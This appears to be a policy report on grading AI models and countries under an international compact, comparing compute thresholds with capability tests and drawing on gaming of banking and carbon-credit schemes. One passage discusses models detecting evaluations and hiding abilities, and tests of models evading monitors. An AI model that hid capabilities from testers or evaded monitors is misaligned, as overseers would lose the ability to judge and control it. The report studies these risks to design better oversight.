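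A threshold based on research spending would be harder to apply across countries than one based on training compute. A billion dollars pays for more researchers in Hangzhou than in San Francisco, while export controls may make chips more expensive there, so the same threshold would represent different amounts of research in the two countries. Counting computing operations instead of dollars would avoid this, but the count would have to separate research from serving customers, since a company with a popular chatbot and no frontier research could have an enormous total. The same chips can do both, and only internal records show how they were used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and let outside evaluators check it.

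Total compute also can't identify which of a developer's models are dangerous. It is better suited to assigning duties that apply to the whole company, such as securing its computers, protecting whistleblowers and admitting inspectors.

### Compute as a first filter

The remaining fix is to use compute only to decide which models get tested. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify its government and submit the model for testing, and the results would decide whether the heaviest duties apply. Stauffacher also pairs compute with capability, but requires compute of 10^26 or more, which would have excluded most of this year's Claude models before anyone tested them.

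A filter should be set much lower, because missing a dangerous model is much worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model would only have to fill in a form and run some tests, whereas a dangerous model that was missed might be released without anyone outside the company examining it. Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable place to start, since companies already calculate whether they have crossed it and testers could manage the dozens of models it would catch each year.

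A compute threshold would need a review fairly soon. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The same drop would take about nine months at the twentyfold rate and about 25 months at the threefold rate. A first review within nine months of agreement would be early enough for all but the most extreme estimates, though treaty bodies seldom work that fast.

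The distilled model in the earlier example would still fall below the filter if its developer had bought the training text and counted only its own 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. So would a small model that gained a dangerous skill through reinforcement learning. Lowering the filter enough to catch every such model would also bring in thousands of ordinary ones. It would take less work to use a power like the Commission's, which can bring in any model on evidence of what it can do, as long as someone looks for that evidence.

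## Can tests of what models can do decide it instead?

A capability trigger imposes duties based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how much compute its training used. It could have covered the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. But an inspector can measure compute by counting chips and hours, while any estimate of a dangerous ability depends on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they try to elicit it.

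### How a trigger works

AI companies have already made voluntary commitments to take precautions, such as improving security or pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy calls these "if-then commitments". Sixteen companies signed safety commitments around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

A compact could turn this into a procedure with five steps:

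1. **Name the ability.** "Biology" is too vague. Testers can look for something like "helping a person with basic training to make a known biological weapon".
2. **Choose tasks that show it.** Testers can't have volunteers make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack with and without a model's help.
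3. **Set a passing score** before testing starts. A model that passes has the dangerous ability, so its developer will usually want it to fail.
4. **Draw the ability out.** Testers call this elicitation. They switch off safeguards, give the model good instructions and tools, and let it try many times.
5. **Attach duties to the result**, such as protecting the model from theft or limiting who can use it.

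Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without a model and 14 of another 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 35%, so the model seems to pass if the passing score is a rise of 20 percentage points. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 8 to 42 points. Even with 160 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 16 to 34 points, which still includes 20.

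Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether duties apply when a test result is uncertain. This model would be exempt if duties applied only when the whole interval was above 20 points, but covered if they applied when any part of it reached 20. The second, stricter rule makes more sense for weapons that could kill thousands of people, and it gives the developer of a harmless model a reason to pay for a larger trial.

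### Biological weapons at one developer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

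Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests about biology and hacking. Mythos blocks less, so only vetted people and organisations get direct access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the next version, describes programmes through which biomedical and security researchers can apply.

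Such precautions can be too broad. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It kept the blocks on riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology. If a treaty had fixed the original blocks in law, many ordinary biologists would have lost access for little benefit.

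The tests for Mythos 5.2 in November show how much judgement the thresholds still need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements:

- Graders estimated that it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
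- 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished in time without it, as did 14 of the 16 in the other.
- No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model tended to overestimate how novel minor changes to existing work were.

Mythos 5.2 was nearly twice as helpful as Opus 5.5 when measured by time saved, but when measured by feasibility it was still a long way from producing a workable plan. Anthropic decided that it had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody knows what number would have changed the decision. If that is right, CB-2 lacks the third step, a passing score, and another company could get the same results and reach the opposite conclusion.

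Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists a change to the company's threshold for novel weapons. A company may have good reasons to refine its own definition, but under a treaty such a change could alter other participants' duties, so they would need a say in it.

### General scores and danger tests

A general capability score sums up how well a model does across many subjects. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses Ho and colleagues' method to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own scale, on which a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4 and solves it about 71% of the time.

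The ranking depends heavily on which tests go into the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese open-weight model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, among others:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Advanced high school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
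| Building attacks on a web browser's code engine | 21.4% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 averages 94.6% on the science and mathematics tests, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview at just under 94%. Mythos Preview's average on the two programming tests is more than twice GLM-5.2's. Only the last test directly measures a dangerous ability.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a similar profile in July 2026. When it came out, it was 95 days behind the best closed models on a general index (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). But it scored only 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

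The opposite profile is more worrying. A small model trained only to design viruses might fail every mathematics and programming test. It might not get a general score, since Epoch AI only rates models with results from at least four benchmarks. A compact that relied on general rankings could miss it.

Kaplan's December 2026 paper on pacing AI development proposes general and specific measures. Faisal lists three of them: a general capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan wants them to help companies coordinate a slowdown, but a compact could also use them to assign duties.

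Unlike pretraining loss, the general score would reflect later training. It can't identify a particular danger, so it would work best as a trigger for the full set of danger tests, which any model that scores well above its predecessors would get. Tests of whether a model can evade monitors also count as danger tests, because a model that can act unobserved is harder to stop.

The research measure describes a company rather than a model. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. At 1.9, a year's research takes a little over six months. A compact could use that figure to set company-wide duties, such as admitting inspectors. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work, and progress in monitoring it,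 deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### How far apart developers and countries are

Analysts usually express the gap by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's result. Raschka does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and Epoch AI does it with its Capabilities Index. Barry uses another Epoch index for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests and published results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

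| Ability | Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| General | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average of the best since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months |
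| Hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | About 5 months |

All of these lags are well under a year. AISI estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed, and AISI's December results suggest that it has since held roughly steady. The lag in hacking doesn't always seem to be longer than the general one, since CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

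China is much closer to the United States on these measures than on computing power, where the American lead is five to one. In general ability, China's best open model is about three months behind America's best closed model and about three months ahead of its best open one. Companies' scores are close enough that their ranking depends on the index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest public estimate of training compute, on one general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models have improved at hacking since early 2025 but have consistently stayed behind American ones.

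A trigger with a fixed passing score would therefore reach American developers first and Chinese ones several months later, without any vote on China's status. It would also have to cover open models. If the duties applied only to closed models, an attacker could wait about half a year and download an open model with similar ability but without the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing closed frontier models doesn't yet cover open ones.

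The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the timing of tests matters. Moonshot launched the model on its own apps in late October and published the weights on 4 November. Between those dates, outsiders could try the model and Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. AISI nevertheless found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks. AISI published this result on 8 December, more than a month after anyone could download the model. A compact could require developers of open models to withhold the weights until the danger tests were finished.

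### When a low score misleads

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. All five models in CAISI's July report scored between 95% and 100% on each of three mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish the strongest model from a free one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks, but Anthropic still judges that its models can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. A test of whether models can help with such weapons may therefore need a passing score above PhD level.

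Developers can also train for well-known tests, or let the answers slip into the training data. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private software test that GLM-5.2 could not have seen, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Inflated scores would at least make a trigger too strict rather than too lax. Private tests also become less reliable over time, so a compact would need people to keep writing new ones.

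**Weak testing** is more dangerous because it makes a capable model look harmless. The mathematics scores CAISI measured were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't tailor its methods to them. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. When a model gets stuck partway, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or just can't follow a long plan. An attacker might fix the second problem with better software around the model.

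Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. AISI gave models five attempts at each of its narrower tasks, whereas a criminal may be able to afford thousands. Testers therefore need to report how much effort they put in, and a passing score should allow for attackers who put in more.

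Estimates of relative ability seem more reliable. When AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens per task, it matched each open model with the same closed models as before. So testers may be fairly good at judging which model is ahead, even if they underestimate what all of them can do. But a trigger depends on absolute ability, which is harder to estimate.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and might hide an ability as a result. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that its models' covert abilities might be stronger, and their awareness of evaluations more common, than it believes. OpenAI's Pachocki expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

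One reply is to train the model further on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that outside auditors use extra training this way to find abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. The method should also help when the model itself is hiding them. But the auditors would need deep access, and the extra training might teach the model the ability rather than reveal it.

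Even with these remedies, testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more convincingly than that it lacks one. Open Philanthropy argues that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. That is a good reason not to let a low score cancel every duty.

### Models and states outside the testing system

The strongest models may never reach outside testers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an earlier unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

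A trigger tied to release would not cover these unreleased models, even though they could be stolen or cause harm inside the company. Testing should begin before a developer's staff use a model widely. That would require outsiders to work inside companies. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Access doesn't guarantee that other governments will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Beijing would probably not accept an American company's low-risk result on those terms, and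 Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese company's.

Most states couldn't run the tests themselves. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia's most advanced chips. It also tested versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. But each test costs little to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the expense comes from building the networks and employing people who understand the results.

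National institutes can share that work. In July 2026, the UK and US institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Other countries could contribute specialists or tests in their own languages without each building a laboratory. But the UK and the United States are close allies and were testing a third country's model. Persuading American and Chinese institutes to test each other's closed models would be much harder, especially since a good test of a model's weapons capabilities is itself dangerous information.

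### Compute decides who is tested, results decide the duties

A compact could use compute as a first filter, set at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and then use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide which models are subject to the heaviest duties. Combining the two methods avoids some of the problems of using either alone.

A hypothetical biology model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and raises novices' success in a weapons simulation from 10% to 50%. A hypothetical translation model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP but makes no measurable difference to novices' success and can't write working attacks.

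| Rule | Cheap, dangerous biology model | Expensive, harmless translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of at least 10^26 FLOP | Light duties | Heavy duties |
| Compute of at least 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous ability | Light duties | Light duties |
| Tests for every model above 10^25 FLOP | Heavy duties | Light duties once the tests are done |

Only the combined rule in the last row gets both right. The second row is Stauffacher's proposal.

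The combined rule does make the translation company pay for tests that find nothing. At the earlier rental price of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, its training run cost about $420 million, so a $5 million testing programme would add about 1% to that. The same programme would add 12% to the biology model's costs and 36% to those of a model just above the filter. It would be fairer to start with cheap automated tests and move to human trials only if a model did well on them.

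Errors would still be common. Suppose testers examine 50 models a year, three of which are dangerous, and their tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. On average, they would flag 2.7 dangerous models and 4.7 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged models would be harmless. Developers would need a quick way to request a second test. Raising the score at which a model is flagged would reduce false alarms, but it would do more harm than good if it let through another model that could help start an epidemic.

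Test results should also expire. Maier reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models in July's hacking test, but by December AISI had found its successor comparable to a leading model from June. The tests were different, so their scores can't show how much the model improved, but the improvement was clearly large enough to justify testing each major version. Developers should also add each version's compute to the total, because an upgrade counted alone could fall below the filter.

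The hardest case is a version of the biology model that takes only 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the filter, so nobody has to test it. Negotiators could set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did at 10^23. National institutes could also test suspicious open models without the developer's permission, because the weights are public. That would often be too late to prevent the release, but the institutes could still warn hospitals and companies that make DNA to order. A closed model of the same size could stay unnoticed unless an employee reported it.

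Tests will often end without a clear answer, as Anthropic's did for CB-2. The company kept Fable 5's biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 even though it judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold. A compact could likewise require some of the heavier duties, such as protection against theft, whenever testers can't rule out a dangerous ability.

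## How could the grading be gamed or disputed?

Developers and governments close to a threshold have a reason to end up on whichever side suits them better. Some might report false figures. Others might keep their true figures low, for example by ending a training run just short of the threshold. A government could also put pressure on whoever chooses the criteria. Inspectors can catch false figures, but they can't do much about true figures that were kept low or criteria that were skewed before inspections began.

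A change made in response to a threshold is a problem only if it lowers the measurement but leaves the danger as it was. If a developer trains a weaker model to avoid the heavier duties, the danger falls, which is the compact's purpose.

Some governments would also want a higher grade than they deserve. An AI compact that reserved seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does, would give governments a reason to exaggerate their capacity. A ministry trying to attract data centres might want its country to count as a leading AI power, while another ministry in the same government applied for funds meant for countries that lack capacity. Graders therefore couldn't assume that every error understated a country's capacity.

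### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

The best evidence on gaming comes from the scoring of globally important banks. Most of the indicators record a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. Banks know the date in advance, and a single point can raise the amount of capital they need. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €800 billion needs another €4 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

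*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tested whether banks shrink temporarily to avoid this, using confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. It looked mainly at privately traded derivatives, measured by notional value, the face amount used to calculate payments.

A fall in banks' derivatives in December proves little by itself, because markets go quiet over the holidays and several other rules also use year-end figures. The researchers therefore compared banks close to a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after the extra capital requirements began to take effect in 2016. The two groups had behaved much alike before, but afterwards the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end.

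Naylor and colleagues estimate that the scoring system causes a year-end fall in derivatives of about €30 trillion, which is 5% of the world total and around half of the December fall. Yet derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's score. Suppose a bank has 300 points on this indicator and cuts its derivatives by a fifth for the last week of the year. Its total score falls by 60 × 6.67%, or 4 points, which is enough to take it from 233 to 229 and save it the €4 billion.

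An earlier study of banks in the European Union, which Naylor and colleagues cite, estimated that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end falls, and that three of them escaped the list. Because scores are shares of a total, one bank's temporary cut also raises the scores of banks that don't make one, as the Basel Committee pointed out in 2024.

Three trade associations that represent banks, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the committee that they did not believe its proposal rested on robust evidence of window-dressing, the usual name for this practice. They have an obvious interest in saying so. But staff at the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Central Bank wrote the study, and outsiders can't rerun its analysis because the data are confidential. The study also qualifies its result for repos, a kind of short-term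 secured loan, where the effect was less robust. Its result for derivatives is still convincing, because it is hard to see why else banks close to an arbitrary threshold would have changed their habits in 2016.

The Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 but did not propose replacing year-end values with averages over the year until March 2024. It published its final amendments on 16 October 2026 and began consulting on a wider review of the scoring method the same day (Basel Committee, 2026). AI changes too quickly for a compact to wait eight years for a correction.

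### Factories that made more waste gas

A grading can also increase real activity. Under the Kyoto Protocol's clean development mechanism, rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Some of these projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

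A hypothetical factory that makes 20,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year could earn 4.68 million credits by destroying its waste gas if the gas amounts to 2% of output, or 7.02 million if it amounts to 3%. At €10 a credit, running the factory less efficiently would be worth an extra €23 million a year.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from registered projects and found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, described two factories whose waste rate rose once credits became available, and several others whose annual refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits. These figures all came from the factories' own submissions and could have been accurate.

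Something similar happened in Russia under another of Kyoto's crediting schemes. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied two chemical plants there in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gas rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

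This evidence shows that factories changed their production to suit the measurement, but it does not prove that the credits raised total emissions. Munnings, Leard and Bento point out that the rules also had conservative features, which gave some projects fewer credits than they had earned, and that the net effect depends on both kinds of error.

An AI compact would create the same incentive if it based future allowances on past activity. If each country's limit on computing power were a percentage of what it used in 2028, for example, every country would have a reason to use as much as it could that year. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing a year that had already ended, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its cut-off date.

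### The ranking that the World Bank abandoned

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Many governments wanted a high rank because investors paid attention to the report. In June 2020, people inside the bank reported irregularities in the data, and the bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

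Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* says that WilmerHale reviewed some 80,000 documents and found that improper changes had raised China seven places, to 78th, in the 2018 edition of the rankings. At the time, the bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member governments, including China's. The investigators also described pressure from the office of the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, to change the method so that China would score better. They also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

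Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive in 2018, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. By then she was running the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the job. The World Bank (2021) discontinued *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation, and did not publish a successor until 2024.

The bank's staff were grading governments that owned the bank and supplied its capital. A compact's secretariat would be in a similar position if the United States and China paid for most of its budget. After people stopped trusting the figures for a few countries, the bank dropped the ranking for all of them. If a compact's grading were abandoned in the same way, developers everywhere could argue that their duties no longer had a valid basis.

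### When cheating pays

Suppose that an undeserved lower grade is worth B to a state, and that inspectors catch cheats with probability p. A state that escapes notice keeps B. One that inspectors catch loses B and pays a penalty F. Cheating then pays on average when:

**(1 − p)B > pF**

If B is 100 and p is 0.2, the left side is 80 and the right side is 0.2F, so F must reach 400 to deter the state. The penalty has to be four times the benefit because the state is four times as likely to get away with cheating as to be caught.

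| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty needed when the benefit is 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 25 |

Improving detection from 5% to 10% reduces the necessary penalty by 1,000, so money spent on inspectors goes furthest where inspection is weakest. The same calculation suggests that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is low. If a developer could save $5 million by skipping a testing programme and committed only one violation, the state would have to catch more than five out of six offenders to make compliance the cheaper choice. (Bad publicity would presumably deter some of them anyway.)

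A caught state often doesn't lose the whole benefit of cheating, although the model assumes it does. A developer that skips its tests and releases an AI model six months early may keep the customers it won. If the state keeps the whole benefit, cheating is worthwhile when B > pF, and the penalty in the example has to rise from 400 to 500.

It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If they wrongly penalise honest states 5% of the time, honest states risk the penalty too, and only the other 15 percentage points of detection deter cheating. The penalty must then be 80 ÷ 0.15, or about 533. An honest state would lose about 27 on average from false accusations, more than a quarter of what it could gain by cheating. Some states would probably refuse to join on those terms.

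Repeated inspections make cheating more likely to be detected. If the chance of detection is 20% each year, independent of other years, a state that cheats for three years has a 49% chance of being caught at least once.

F is the hardest term to represent in the formula. No court can fine the United States or China several times what it gains from an AI project. Other governments could withhold chips, test results or access to their markets, but a large country could retaliate, and the leaders who decided to cheat might be out of office by then. A penalty also comes too late if an untested model has already helped someone start an epidemic. A compact would therefore have to rely mainly on checks before release for the most dangerous models.

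### Why honest parties would disagree

Even if nobody cheated, governments would argue about grades. Many armed forces will use AI on classified computers, and a government may refuse to reveal how many of these computers it has. Other governments then can't tell whether they run a frontier model or a modest system for sorting satellite photographs.

Companies also have secrets. A model's size, the amount of text used to train it and the length of its training run would help a grader check how much compute was used, but would also help a competitor copy the model. For a similar reason, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most informative when assessing the company.

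Competent analysts can also get different answers from the same records. Suppose a data centre logged 70 million chip-hours for one training run. The run used about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP if each chip sustained 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP if each sustained 5 × 10^14. Both speeds are plausible, but only the second puts the model above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The weights in a composite index can move a country from one tier to another, and more data wouldn't settle what they should be, because governments disagree about what matters. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements that delegations made at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Those delegations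 would probably need years to agree on how much "responsible AI" should count in a country's score.

A compact could at least prevent countries from benefiting from secrecy. Stanford's researchers usually fill a gap in a country's data with the median, which can understate the capacity of a country that is hiding some of it. A grader could instead use the top of the plausible range until the country supplied a better figure. This would barely affect the United States and China, which would be in the top tier on almost any estimate, and both could keep their military secrets. It would matter more for a country with a large classified programme that was just below a threshold.

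The rule would be unfair to a poor country that has no statistics because it has nobody to collect them. Graders would have to distinguish governments that can't report from those that won't, and help the first group collect the data.

### Who could do the grading

| Grader | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The parties, by vote | Governments more readily accept decisions they took part in | They have a stake in the result |
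| A technical secretariat | It can apply one method to everybody | It depends on members for money and data |
| The UN's scientific panel | It has scientific standing and members from many countries | It has no inspectors |
| A network of national institutes | Some already test frontier models | Each would be assessing its own country's companies |

The parties to the Montreal Protocol run its classification of countries themselves, and this has worked because the classification rests mostly on one number. Where the criteria are vague, members protect their own positions, as China long did with its developing-country status at the World Trade Organization. The members of an AI compact should probably vote on its general rules but not on individual grades.

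An AI secretariat could calculate and publish grades while home states enforced the duties, so it wouldn't need police powers. Banking has a similar arrangement, in which the decisions of the Basel Committee (2026) have no legal force and national regulators make banks hold the extra capital. To avoid the World Bank's difficulties, the secretariat would need several years' funding in advance and a public record of every change to its data.

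The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts are meant to summarise research on AI's benefits and risks without prescribing policy. The panel would be suited to the threshold reviews that Stauffacher proposes, since the relation between compute and danger is a scientific question. It would be less suited to deciding whether a particular company has crossed the threshold, because that requires access to the company's records. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the wider UN process is meant to connect existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator, and can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

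National institutes come closest to having the necessary skills. A developer's home institute could do the main tests, and an institute from another country could repeat a sample of them. The United States and China might both accept testers from a third country that has good relations with each, such as Singapore.

Under the most workable arrangement, the scientific panel would recommend thresholds, the institutes would measure models, and the secretariat would apply the published rule to the results. Governments could overturn a grade only by a large majority, so no country could veto its own grade. The World Trade Organization's dispute system has a stricter version of this safeguard, under which a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

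### Which remedies would help

Using several indicators does not by itself prevent gaming. The bank formula has 13, and banks still found one that was easy to reduce. Averaging the indicators lets a participant choose which one to cut. A better design for AI would apply the heavier duties when any one of a few indicators is high, such as compute, a test result or other strong evidence of a dangerous ability. To avoid those duties, a developer would have to keep every indicator low, which is difficult while building a powerful model. The rule would also catch a larger number of harmless models, so it would work best as a reason to test a model.

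**Averages over time** reduce the effect of temporary changes. If a bank scores 300 on an indicator for 245 working days and 240 for the last five, its year-end value is 240 but its daily average is 298.8. A compact could use daily or monthly averages to measure how much computing power a country hosts.

Averages would be a mistake for training runs, because a developer that trained one dangerous model in January and did nothing for the rest of the year would have a low average. The Basel Committee already counts activities such as payments by their total over the year rather than their average, and totals would suit training compute for the same reason.

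Independent checks make false reports easier to detect, particularly when the information comes from parties with different interests. To deceive the assessors, a developer, its data centre operator and its chip supplier would all have to give the same false account. Publishing data also helps, since outsiders discovered the HFC-23 problem in documents that the factories themselves had submitted.

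Graders could save money by asking for the most detailed records only from developers close to a threshold, similar to an approach the Basel Committee considered for banks. The Committee also warned that averaging only some indicators could shift window-dressing to the others, so a compact would still need random checks elsewhere.

Letting graders overrule a suspicious result seems to help. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a threshold shrank less at the end of the year than banks just below it. They suggest that the banks above it expected supervisors to put them back in the higher bucket if they fell below. The study doesn't test that explanation, but it fits the Basel rules, which make it easier for supervisors to raise a bank's grade than to lower it.

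**Scheduled reviews** keep a threshold from drifting. For its own version of the bank surcharge, the US Federal Reserve uses fixed weights alongside the international method. Its proposal *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (March 2026) reports that, between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight American banks on the list rose by 18% under the fixed weights but fell by 3% as shares of the world total. The Federal Reserve concluded that some of the rise reflected economic growth and inflation, and proposed dividing the weights by 1.2 and then adjusting them every year for economic growth.

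Adjusting a threshold automatically leaves less to lobby about, but it requires a reliable index. Economists measure GDP fairly well, whereas estimates of efficiency gains in AI training are very uncertain. People would therefore have to review an AI threshold, and companies would try to influence the reviewers. A review can easily reduce how many participants disclose their figures. Walker (2026) calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the reporting threshold to €350 billion would mean 60% fewer additional banks publish their figures. That may be a sensible saving, since these banks are far from the top. Before anyone votes on an AI threshold, the reviewers should have to publish which developers would gain or lose from each option.

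**A right of appeal** protects honest participants from errors and would make them more willing to accept large penalties. But an appeals process can break down. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a dispute can still file an appeal, which leaves the ruling unresolved.

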